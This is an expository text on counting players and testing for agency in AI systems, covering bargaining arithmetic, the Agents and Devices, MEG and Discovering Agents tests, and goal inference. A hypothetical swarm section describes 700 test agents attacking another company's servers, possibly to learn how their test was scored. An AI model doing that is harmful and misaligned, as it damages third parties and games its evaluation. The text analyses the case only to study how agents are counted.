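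The same questions arise when one system runs at different times. In Conitzer's example, a two-day lockdown is so monotonous that people forget what day it is and what they did before. Each morning, a person can eat a cookie that raises her utility by 1 that day and lowers it by 3 the next, and she cares only about the current day. If she treats herself on the other day as a separate player, eating the cookie gains her 1 whatever that player does. But if she expects to make the same choice on both days, eating gives her 1 if today is the first day and 1 − 3 = −2 if it is the second. If the two days are equally likely, eating gives her −0.5 on average, so she does better not to eat it.

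How we count instances can also change what a system should believe. Conitzer imagines car software that intervenes whenever the driver makes a major error and keeps no record of its interventions. Suppose good and bad drivers are equally common, and good drivers make one such error while bad drivers make two. When the software intervenes, the chance that the driver is good is 1/2 if it counts drivers and 1/3 if it counts interventions. Philosophers disagree about which count is right, and have long debated the question through a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty.

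Instances that share a goal can still fail to behave as one agent. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes a case in which each instance chooses once, all of them value the same stream of rewards, and each does the best it can given its beliefs about its successors. Suppose the usual choice gives a reward of 1 per step and a better one gives 2, with a discount factor of 0.9. Every instance believes that if it departs from the usual choice, its successors will respond with a choice that gives 0 forever. Keeping to the usual choice is then worth 10 and switching is worth 2, so every instance keeps to it and none tests the belief. If they trusted each other to make the better choice, they could get 20.

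The threat in this example isn't very credible, because the successors would be punishing themselves. Even so, the example shows that knowing a system's goal isn't enough to infer that its instances will act as one player, because that also depends on what the instances expect of each other.

### Scaffolds and characters

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, stores notes for it and carries out the actions it chooses. The agent's goal may be a sentence that a user typed, its planning happens in the model, and its memory is a file.

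The part of the system that counts as the player depends on what the other side wants to do. For reciprocity, the memory file matters most. If an operator deletes it, the next run won't retaliate for yesterday's defection even though the model is the same, whereas retaliation may continue if the operator replaces the model and keeps the file. In bargaining, the other side needs to know the system's payoffs, which come largely from the user's instructions. To change how the system behaves in general, the other side has to deal with the developer who trains the model.

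One model can also act as several players. Suppose a buyer and a seller both use assistants that run on the same model. The assistants are two players in the sale, because each has its own instructions and private information, and a gain for one may be a loss for the other. Several models can also act as one player, as when a firm gives its customer-service assistant a name and a manner but runs it on two different models depending on how busy the firm is. A customer who makes a deal with that character will expect both models to honour it.

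Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, discusses such cases in *The Pando Problem* (2025). Pando is a stand of aspen in Utah whose tens of thousands of trunks share a single root system, so it looks like a forest but is in one sense a single tree. People rarely face this difficulty with each other, because a person's body, memory and character normally come together. In AI systems they can be separate, so a rule such as "cooperate with whoever cooperated last time" can be read in several ways.

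### Groups that act as one agent

Firms and committees raised the counting question long before software did. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. Their argument starts from a problem with voting. Suppose a firm will expand its robot fleet only if demand is high and it can find enough staff, and its three directors vote as follows:

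| | Is demand high? | Can we find staff? | Should we expand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure that meets a few modest requirements gives consistent results for every possible set of opinions. To guarantee consistency, a group must drop at least one of these requirements, for example by voting only on the conditions and letting those votes decide whether to expand. This firm would then expand, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. A rival who polled the directors about expansion would predict the wrong move, so the rival has good reason to treat the firm itself as the player.

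Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, asks what distinguishes a real "superagent" from several agents who happen to be together, and says he has no satisfactory answer. In practice he applies Dennett's test, which asks whether treating the collective as an agent helps to predict it. A corporation usually passes and a crowd in a shopping centre usually doesn't. He thinks the field lacks a mathematical theory that treats a group and its members as the same kind of object. Such a theory could describe conflicts between levels, such as a group that gains agency as its members lose it. Existing game theory doesn't qualify, because it represents players and coalitions differently.

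A commenter on Kulveit's post suggested that a set of agents has collective intent if their joint decision is the unique best one for some single goal and some set of beliefs about the rest of the world. For example, suppose two players each flip a fair coin, one hoping the coins will match and the other hoping they won't. Each has a reason to flip, since the other could exploit a predictable choice. But a joint planner, whatever its goal, could do at least as well by picking its favourite result directly. No single goal therefore makes two independent flips uniquely best, so the criterion counts the players as two agents rather than one.

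The criterion is also too generous. If both players choose heads, we can always invent a joint goal of getting two heads, so any pair of predictable machines would count as having collective intent. The criterion would need some limit on which goals are plausible. The commenter called the model extremely simplistic.

### How the count changes a bargain

Miscounting the agents can change what a theory recommends even if everything else is right. Suppose two delivery firms are negotiating over one hour a day in a loading zone, and neither gets any of it unless they agree. John Nash's bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the firms' gains. If the first firm gets x and the second gets 1 − x, the product x(1 − x) is largest at x = 1/2.

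Suppose the second firm's system counts two of the first firm's robots as separate players. There are then three shares, and their product is largest when each is 1/3, so the first firm gets 2/3 of the hour. The result is the same if both robots care only about their firm's total share, x, because the product is then x · x · (1 − x), which is also largest at x = 2/3. In general, a side that counts as k players against one gets k/(k + 1) of the hour, so an operator could gain by presenting one system under many identities.

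In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi discussed the same arithmetic under the name "joint-bargaining paradox". Three independent bargainers get 1/3 each. If two of them bargain as one, they get 1/2 between them, less than the 2/3 they would get separately. This is surprising because people usually join forces to become stronger.

The formula gives such results because every player can veto the deal. When two robots can refuse separately, their rival has to satisfy both, and it may make sense for their side to get more. But if one controller decides for both, they will always accept or refuse together, and the second veto adds nothing. So for this kind of bargaining, we should count independent powers to refuse rather than bodies, programs or names.

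Other rules need a different count from the Nash bargain, where what matters is that the two robots have one veto between them. If three players divide the hour by majority vote, two that always vote together can take all of it. Someone who overlooked their shared plan and counted them as independent might wrongly expect each player to get about a third.

### Counting the players in a swarm

Suppose a company is testing 1,200 AI agents that run separately and can message each other, and 700 of them join in an attack on another company's servers. The question of how many players this involves has at least three defensible answers.

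One possible count is 700. The agents ran separately, so they didn't all have the same information, and the other 500 didn't join. But different behaviour doesn't prove that there were different players, because a system following a single policy can join in some situations and stay out in others.

Another answer is that the participants formed one collective agent. If they shared an aim, such as finding out how the test was scored, and divided the work, we could predict their joint behaviour better from a single goal than from 700 separate ones. But a shared aim alone wouldn't show that they were one agent, as the problem of self-distrusting instances illustrates. We would also need to know whether they relied on one another to carry out a common plan.

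The third answer is the company that ran the test. It could stop the agents, and unlike any single instance, it would still exist the following month and could be held responsible for what happened. A company can also respond to a threat, a lawsuit or a proposal for new rules, whereas threatening an instance with later retaliation would make little sense if the instance would end with the test. But counting the company as one agent would have done little to help someone defending the servers that week predict what 700 separately running agents would try next.

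## Testing whether a system is an agent

Once the delivery robot has picked out something that might be an agent, such as an unfamiliar machine in a loading yard, it needs a way to check. Researchers have proposed three formal tests. One compares how well goals and fixed rules explain the machine's behavior. Another measures how much better that behavior can be predicted by assuming a goal than by guessing. The third changes the effects of the machine's actions to see whether its policy changes. All three draw partly on Dennett's intentional stance, but they need very different evidence and can give different results for the same machine.

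### Comparing goals with fixed rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a contest between two kinds of explanation. A device description says directly what the system does in each situation. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the action that serves it best. The observer lists many descriptions of each kind, gives each one a weight, and works out how probable they make the observed behaviour. If x stands for the system's inputs and y for its outputs, then

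- M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x) is the probability of the behaviour if the system is a device;
- M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x) is its probability if the system is an agent;
- P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Here d runs over the device rules, u runs over the goals, and π_u is the policy of a mostly rational agent with goal u. The weights in each sum add up to 1. The last line is Bayes' rule for an observer who starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device.

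Suppose the machine in the loading yard could be heading for any of 25 doors, and the only devices on the list are four that always move in one direction. Each door gets a weight of 1/25 and each device a weight of 1/4. Under every description, the machine makes the predicted move with probability 0.9 and each of the three other moves with probability 1/30. The machine then travels ten steps due east to a door. "Always go east" and "go to that door" both predict every step, so each gives the path a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the other descriptions fit so badly that we can ignore them, only the weights differ, and they favour the device by 25 to 4. The probability that the machine is an agent is therefore 4/29, or about 14 per cent. It would be the same after a hundred steps east, because both explanations would predict every step equally well.

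Suppose a parked van blocks the way and the machine goes round it by the shortest route. Only the goal predicts this detour. Each step that only the goal predicts multiplies the odds in favour of the agent by 0.9 ÷ (1/30) = 27. One such step turns odds of 25 to 4 against into 4.3 to 1 in favour, and four make them about 85,000 to 1.

The result depends heavily on what is on the lists. If the observer had included a device that turns whenever something is in front of it, that device might have predicted the detour too. Orseau and colleagues used a much larger set of devices in their experiments, on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the only possible goals. A device's next move could depend on its last move and on what was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules even without noise. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a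 better explanation, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Behaviour | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at every wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

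These verdicts are sensible. Even the very inefficient route counts as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. The machine that switched goals counts as an agent only because the observer allowed for changes of goal. If the observer had assumed one fixed goal, the agent score would have been 92.1, and the device explanation would have scored better.

The weights are hard to choose. A natural choice is to give a description that takes ℓ bits of computer code a weight of 2^−ℓ, so that simpler descriptions count for more. But a program that plans its way to a goal is also a program, so the list of devices contains every agent. The device explanation can therefore never score worse than the agent explanation by more than the length of the planner's code. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, but then almost anything may look like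 an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time that agent descriptions spend planning. To compensate, they suggest penalising the goals too, for example by counting their length twice. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends partly on the size of that second penalty.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that citing a goal could not shorten it. The test also uses only what the system actually did, so a rock that happens to block a drainpipe could pass even though it has no purpose.

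### Measuring how much a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the contest with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better than chance an observer could predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal with some degree of competence. For a single choice among n options, the formulas are

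π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

MEG = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(d | s) − log₂(1/n)]

Here s is what the system observes, d is its choice, U is the utility it may be pursuing, and β is its competence. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the better option more reliably. Of all the policies that achieve the goal equally well, this is the most random, so using it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the goal itself. For a system that makes many choices, we add up the terms.

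Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each half the time, and goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. It gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

1. The best β is the one at which the model also picks the cheese 90 per cent of the time, which is ln 3, or about 1.1.
2. The average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's choice is 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = −0.47.
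3. For a coin flip the figure is log₂ ½ = −1.
4. The score is the difference, 0.53 bits.

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0. The mouse in MacDermott and colleagues' example finds it 80 per cent of the time and scores 0.28 bits (they give it as 0.19 in natural logarithms). The score measures evidence, and it adds up over repeated choices. The machine that took the shorter way to a depot at nine junctions out of ten scores 5.3 bits over the ten choices. 2 to the power 5.3 is about 40, which is the depot hypothesis's advantage over random turning.

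A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese. MEG can therefore distinguish a device that always moves in one direction from something that follows the cheese, as long as the cheese sometimes moves. But the same mouse scores a full bit for the goal of being on the right. Any system without randomness gets the maximum score if the observer allows goals about the system's own actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

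MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't depend on the units of utility and that it is 0 for anything the system can't affect. But a mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because its choices are just as predictable from where the cheese is. The researchers note that one could put a minus sign in front of such scores.

If the observer doesn't know the goal, she can choose an outcome the system might care about, try every utility function over it, and keep the highest score. In larger worlds, a neural network can represent the unknown utility function, and an algorithm adjusts the network and β together. The observer also doesn't need to look far ahead, because if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome. For example, a machine that heads for the yard's only gate to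 deliver a parcel across town will show up as directed at the gate. The observer can't tell from the score whether the gate is its goal or only on the way.

MacDermott and colleagues tried their method on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. They made the goal easier by enlarging the target from one square to several. An optimal policy's score for the true goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a purpose, because more policies would succeed by accident. For the same reason, the delivery robot can't learn much from seeing a machine avoid collisions in an empty street.

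They also tested policies that made some moves at random. When 10 per cent of moves were random, the true goal scored only 2.4, while the search over unknown goals found one that scored 26.1. So a policy built from a known goal looked much more strongly directed at some other goal. One likely reason is that, in the model, a competent agent makes fewer mistakes where they do more harm, while these policies made as many beside the cliff as anywhere else.

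MEG can also wrongly give the rock a high score. Suppose the rock could have been any of eight sizes and only one would block the drainpipe. If we treat its size as a choice and the blocked pipe as the goal, the rock scores 3 bits, the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues accept a related weakness, that the score describes behaviour only in the conditions where the observer measured it. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the start and so spend their time in different places. The researchers suggest measuring the score again after changing the system's surroundings, but leave that to future work.

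### Changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm meets this definition because it would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock in a pipe does not meet the definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy. With probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when it is on the left. The probability is

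pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left finds the cheese with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. If an experimenter changes the ice so that p = 0.25, going right finds the cheese with probability 0.30 and going left with probability 0.70. A mouse that learns this will switch to going left, while a clockwork toy that always rolls right will not change direction.

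The change to the ice is a mechanism intervention, because it changes how the mouse's position depends on its choice and gives the mouse a chance to find out. Pushing the mouse sideways once, without warning, would not count as one. In practice, the experimenter changes the ice for a long series of trials, waits until the mouse's behaviour settles, and then records its policy.

The test works with three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism, which is the rule that sets it. These are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice, and the placing of the cheese. Algorithm 1 works out how all six are connected:

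1. Pick two of the six and hold the other four fixed. Change one of the pair and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Here the mouse's policy responds both to the ice and to the placing of the cheese.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, check whether the system cares about the variable for its own sake, by cutting that variable off from everything it affects. If position no longer made any difference to getting the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is.
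3. Check that the system adapts because of what its choice brings about, by cutting the choice off from its effects. If the experimenter always carried the mouse to a square picked in advance, it would have no reason to adapt to the placing of the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow "terminal" if the response persists with the cut in step 2 but disappears with the cut in step 3. Algorithm 2 then uses these arrows to identify the agents. A terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of something an agent wants to the mechanism of a decision it makes. Decisions and goals connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent, and all other variables are classed as chance. In the example, this gives one agent, which decides whether to go left or right and wants cheese.

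The output is what game theory takes as given: a list of players, with each player's decisions and goals. Neither of the other tests produces this. Kenton and colleagues prove that the output is correct under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions affect its own goals, and its decisions and goals form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
2. After any change, every agent responds in the best way it can, given what the others do.
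3. An agent that is indifferent between policies always breaks the tie in the same way, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes, and the agents can find out.

No real pedestrian satisfies the second assumption. Kenton and colleagues say that the algorithm still finds decisions under weaker conditions, but it may then also label things as decisions that are not.

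They think the first assumption is the most likely to exclude interesting cases. Suppose a person and a household robot both want whatever the person prefers, but only the person knows what that is. Algorithm 2 counts them as one agent because they share a goal, even though they have different information. In another of their cases, one agent's choice affects only a second agent's payoff, and the first agent's payoff depends on what the second agent does. The algorithm labels the first agent's decision as chance. Yet the first agent may have good reason to choose carefully, because the second agent's policy responds to its own. The test can therefore miss a player whose only motive is this kind of reciprocity.

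### Systems made of parts

Many learning programs have two components, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates the reward for each possible action, and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The action changes the state of the world, and that determines the real reward.

Algorithm 1 finds that the critic adapts to changes in how the world produces rewards, because its estimates must be accurate. The actor only follows those estimates, so it doesn't adapt to such changes when the critic's policy is held fixed. Algorithm 2 therefore identifies both as agents, where the actor's goal is to follow the critic's advice and the critic's goal is to give accurate advice. If the observer leaves out the inner variables and models only the action, the state and the reward, there is a single agent trying to influence the state and get reward.

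Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions but warn against a third, which treats only the critic as an agent. The two components together steer the world towards reward, but a modeller who uses the third description may conclude that the system does not aim to change the world, because the critic's only goal is to give accurate advice.

They find a similar mistake in the analysis of recommendation systems. Critics worry that such a system might push its users towards extreme views because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of its actual clicks. But if engineers built the model from past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model, and therefore the system's policy. By this test, the system may still be influencing people's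 opinions in pursuit of its goal.

### Why a frozen policy fails

If an engineer rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still turn the heater on whenever the room was cold. The thermostat is therefore not an agent under the causal definition. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

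Kenton and colleagues say the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning. Like the driving policy that learned to edge forward among pedestrians, such a policy changes only if its developers retrain it, so the training process passes the test but the finished policy fails. They consider this a useful insight because simple agents often get their purposes from whatever made them.

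The other tests may give the opposite result. Orseau and colleagues use the example of the network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go well. Described as a device, the network is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it can also be described very briefly as an agent: "it wants to win at Go". Someone who wants to predict its next move should therefore treat it as an agent.

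A language model is harder to classify. Its parameters are also fixed after training, but if a user tells it that two buttons have swapped functions, it may press the other one. Kenton and colleagues say that their test reliably counts people as agents and that it is easy to tell a person about a change. By the same reasoning, a model that adapts when told should pass. But a critic could answer that the message is only another input, and that the model's rule for turning inputs into outputs hasn't changed.

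MacDermott and colleagues make a similar objection. The test requires someone to label some variables as mechanisms and the rest as ordinary variables, but it gives no criterion for what makes a variable a mechanism. They describe the mouse once with these labels and once without, and the test finds an agent only in the first version, though the two are essentially the same model.

The test's result depends on which variables the model includes, as an example from Kenton and colleagues shows. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings may or may not be correct. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the readings, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, and the goal if we leave out the readings. We could defend each description, since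 somebody did decide to make a thermometer of that kind. But the robot might conclude that it is dealing with the thermometer when it is dealing with the designer.

### Why goals stay underdetermined

Even when a system passes one of these tests, we may still be unsure what it wants. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of doubt. The first is representational. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change what an agent does, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The constant reward, which fits any behaviour, is also a representational problem. The second source is experimental, because the observer hasn't yet seen the agent in a situation where two possible goals would lead to different choices.

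Varying the environment removes the experimental kind, as a participant in the 2021 thread pointed out. Amin and Singh show that this takes only a small number of experiments if the observer can choose how actions lead to outcomes. For example, suppose we know that a machine likes the charging point best and the car park least, and we want to know how it rates the depot on a scale where the charging point is 1 and the car park is 0. We offer it a choice between the depot and a gate that leads to the charging point half the time and to the car park otherwise. If it chooses the depot, it rates the depot at 0.5 or more, and we repeat the choice with the odds of reaching the charging point raised to 75 per cent. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after ten answers we know the rating to within about 0.001.

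Real observers can rarely choose environments so freely. Amin and Singh also consider an observer limited to a fixed set of environments, and find that picking the most informative one at each step is nearly optimal. A later paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also uses several tasks to reduce the ambiguity, aiming to generalise to new tasks.

These results assume that the agent always makes the best choice for its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

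Suppose a machine always gives way to the delivery robot. At least four explanations fit everything it does:

| What the machine wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To give way because this prevents collisions | Sensibly |
| To cause collisions | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By following a fixed rule, whatever the reward |
| To do exactly what it does, for its own sake | By taking the action with the highest immediate reward |

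Watching the machine in more places won't help, because the four explanations can predict the same behavior in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Every explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. The last two explanations in the table add almost nothing to the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of someone's wants and weaknesses is more complicated. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only two minus signs, so the resulting explanation is about as simple as the original.

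The argument depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann consider such languages unreasonable, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled what a reasonable one is. They conclude that an observer needs some assumptions about goals or planning that observation can't supply. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

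All three tests make assumptions of this kind. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes the best action, and Kenton and colleagues assume that it always does. MacDermott and colleagues allow for any level of competence, including a negative one, which is why their score doesn't distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that avoids it.

How much this matters depends on the observer's goal. The four explanations predict the same moves, so a robot that only needs to predict whether the machine will give way can use any of them. An assistant that wants to help the machine has to choose, because it would act in opposite ways depending on whether the machine wants to prevent collisions or cause them. The choice can also matter for prediction, because the robot never sees the machine's whole policy. It has to guess what the machine will do in new situations, and explanations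 that fit the past equally well may lead to different guesses.

### Applying the tests to language models

The causal definition has begun to influence how people describe AI products. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on Kenton and colleagues' proposal. The term refers to what a system does, whether or not it has experiences.

Tests on language models have to separate a lack of purpose from a lack of ability. A model may fail at a long task because it can't do one of the steps, or because it doesn't apply abilities that it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (April 2025) counts only the second kind of failure against a model's goal-directedness. Suppose a model, when asked, can compare prices and place orders correctly 95 per cent of the time each. If the two kinds of error are independent, it should buy the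 cheapest item about 90 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, the 30-point shortfall suggests that it didn't fully use its abilities. The study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most were not fully goal-directed, though these results may not hold for current models.

The experimenter states the goal in the instructions, so this measure doesn't require searching for an unknown one. It helps a developer find out whether a model will carry out a task. It is less useful when the delivery robot meets a machine whose instructions it can't read.

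*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of the model's internal representations. The behavioural tests begin with ordinary measures of ability, then alter the environment in controlled ways and give the agent tasks with several goals, to see whether its goal-directed behaviour carries over. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested that examining a model's internal representations might solve two of their own problems, since it could show which outcomes a system is tracking and whether it would keep pursuing them in new conditions.

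In a more theoretical proposal, Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo define agency by whether we can interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about parts of the world it can't observe. A robot that remembers which doors it has tried might pass this test, but an observer would need access to its memory to find out.

### Using the tests outside the laboratory

A developer can run a program thousands of times in simulation and change its surroundings at will, but the delivery robot can't do this with a stranger. The table shows what each test would require of the robot.

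| | What it must choose beforehand | What it must be able to do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and Devices | Lists of goals and device rules, with weights | See the system's inputs and outputs, and work out the best action for each goal | A probability that the system is an agent |
| MEG | Which variables are choices and which are possible targets | Try other policies in the same environment | A score for each goal |
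| Discovering Agents | All the relevant variables and their mechanisms | Change each mechanism, let the system learn, and repeat | A list of agents with their decisions and goals |

Of these, only the test in Agents and Devices can work from watching alone, and it still needs a good map. The robot can't identify a detour as the shortest way to a door unless its map shows where the walls are. It must also estimate what the other machine can see.

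The causal test takes by far the most work. The mouse's world has six variables and mechanisms, which make 30 ordered pairs, and for each pair the algorithm may have to try many settings of the other four. After each change, the mouse needs time to learn. If it starts with no idea whether going right finds the cheese 70 or 30 per cent of the time, it needs about nine tries on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. Kenton and colleagues point out that more efficient procedures exist but require further assumptions, and that strictly the experimenter would need infinitely many trials to measure a policy exactly. The robot may be unable to run repeated trials on a particular pedestrian, because it may meet them only once.

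The robot can sometimes use changes that happen anyway. When roadworks close one side of a street, a pedestrian heading for the station will cross over, while a machine with a fixed route may drive up to the barrier and stop. However, the robot can't be sure that the closure caused the change in behaviour, as it could be if it had closed that side itself. Kenton and colleagues leave for future work the question of when observation alone is enough.

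The robot can also change some consequences itself by saying what it will do. If it defected as a test, a player using tit-for-tat and a machine hard-coded with it would both retaliate, so the robot couldn't tell them apart. Announcing that today is their last meeting might distinguish them, because only the player would then have a reason to defect. This is a small-scale mechanism intervention, and it needs only one trial. The drawback is that the robot has to be cheated to find out that the other is a player.

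## Learning to recognise agents from observation

People decide that something is an agent much faster than any formal test could. A pedestrian who sees an unfamiliar machine swerve round a parked van will probably conclude at once that it is going somewhere, without a definition of agency or a series of trials. Psychologists have studied this ability since the 1940s, mostly by showing people animations of simple shapes, and AI researchers now show similar animations to machines.

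### What people see in moving shapes

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described living beings, usually people, and in a typical story the large triangle bullies the two smaller shapes. Another 44 students watched the film backwards. Most also saw living beings, though their stories varied more.

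The shapes have no faces or limbs, so the viewers must have relied on movement. Later experiments found several cues that even infants notice: an object starts to move without a push, changes shape as it moves, follows an irregular path, affects things it doesn't touch, or takes turns with something else. These cues are useful but unreliable. An automatic door starts to move without a push and responds to each visitor, while a person asleep on a bench shows almost none of them.

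In a 2009 study of how people perceive chasing, Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl showed participants several moving discs and asked whether one of them, the "wolf", was chasing another, the "sheep". The researchers varied how far the wolf's heading could stray from a direct course towards the sheep. At 0 degrees it always headed straight for the sheep, and at 30 degrees its heading could be off by up to 30 degrees on either side. People easily detected direct pursuit, but their accuracy fell as the permitted angle grew.

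A wolf that heads less directly towards the sheep can still close in quickly. If it picks its headings evenly from the permitted range and the sheep stays still some way off, it closes the distance at about 95 per cent of its full speed when the limit is 30 degrees, 83 per cent at 60 degrees and 64 per cent at 90 degrees. In another of the experiments, participants steered the sheep and tried to escape. They did worst at intermediate angles, where the wolf was hard to pick out but still gaining on them. A delivery robot that relied on the same cue would notice a machine driving straight at it but might miss one that followed it more loosely.

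### What infants expect of an agent

In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues tested whether twelve-month-old infants expect agents to act efficiently. One group watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly reached a large circle by jumping over a block. A comparison group saw the small circle make the same jump when the block was not in its way. The researchers then removed the block and showed both groups two endings, one in which the small circle jumped as before and one in which it went straight to the large circle.

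Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. Those who had seen the circle clear an obstacle looked longer at the jump than at the straight path, even though they had seen the jump many times and the straight path was new to them. The comparison group showed no such difference. The first group had apparently learned that the circle wanted to reach the other one and would take the shortest way available.

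Infants also use effort to judge what an agent wants. In a 2017 study by Shari Liu and colleagues, ten-month-olds saw a character clear a higher barrier to reach one target than it was willing to clear for another. The infants then expected the character to choose the target it had worked harder for.

Chimpanzees, rhesus macaques and cotton-top tamarins also seem to expect agents to act efficiently. A study that compared dogs with infants suggests that dogs can recognise an object as an agent when it steers round obstacles, but may not notice whether it takes an efficient route to a goal. A robot with only the dogs' ability could probably avoid collisions, but it couldn't work out what another machine was trying to do.

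### Inferring goals by inverse planning

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people infer goals by running a model of planning backwards. Planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts from what someone did and asks which goal would have made it a sensible thing to do. In a simple version,

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

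P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β · d)

Here g is a possible goal, s is the situation in which the agent takes action a, d is the number of steps still needed after that action, and β measures how reliably the agent picks efficient actions.

Suppose the delivery robot is watching another machine in a yard laid out as a grid. A charging point lies four squares east of the machine, and a depot lies four squares east and four north. The robot sets β to 1 and proceeds as follows:

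1. It gives each possible goal a prior probability, here 50 per cent.
2. For each goal, it works out how many steps would remain after each of the four possible moves.
3. It converts these numbers into probabilities. A machine bound for the charging point goes east with probability 0.71 and north with probability 0.10. A machine bound for the depot does either with probability 0.44.
4. It sees the machine go east, multiplies each prior by the probability of that move, and rescales. The charging point is now at 62 per cent.
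5. It repeats this for each new move. When the machine turns north, the depot rises to 74 per cent, and after a second step north it reaches 95 per cent.

The second step explains the infants' expectations. If a van had blocked the way east, going north would also have been a sensible way to reach the charging point, so the turn would have been much weaker evidence for the depot. In the same way, a jump fits the goal of reaching the other circle when a block is in the way, but fits it badly when nothing is.

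Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple room with three marked goals, and asked them at various points how likely each goal was. The model's probabilities closely matched people's ratings. The match was closest when the model allowed the figure's goal to change, because people quickly revised their judgement when the figure turned back.

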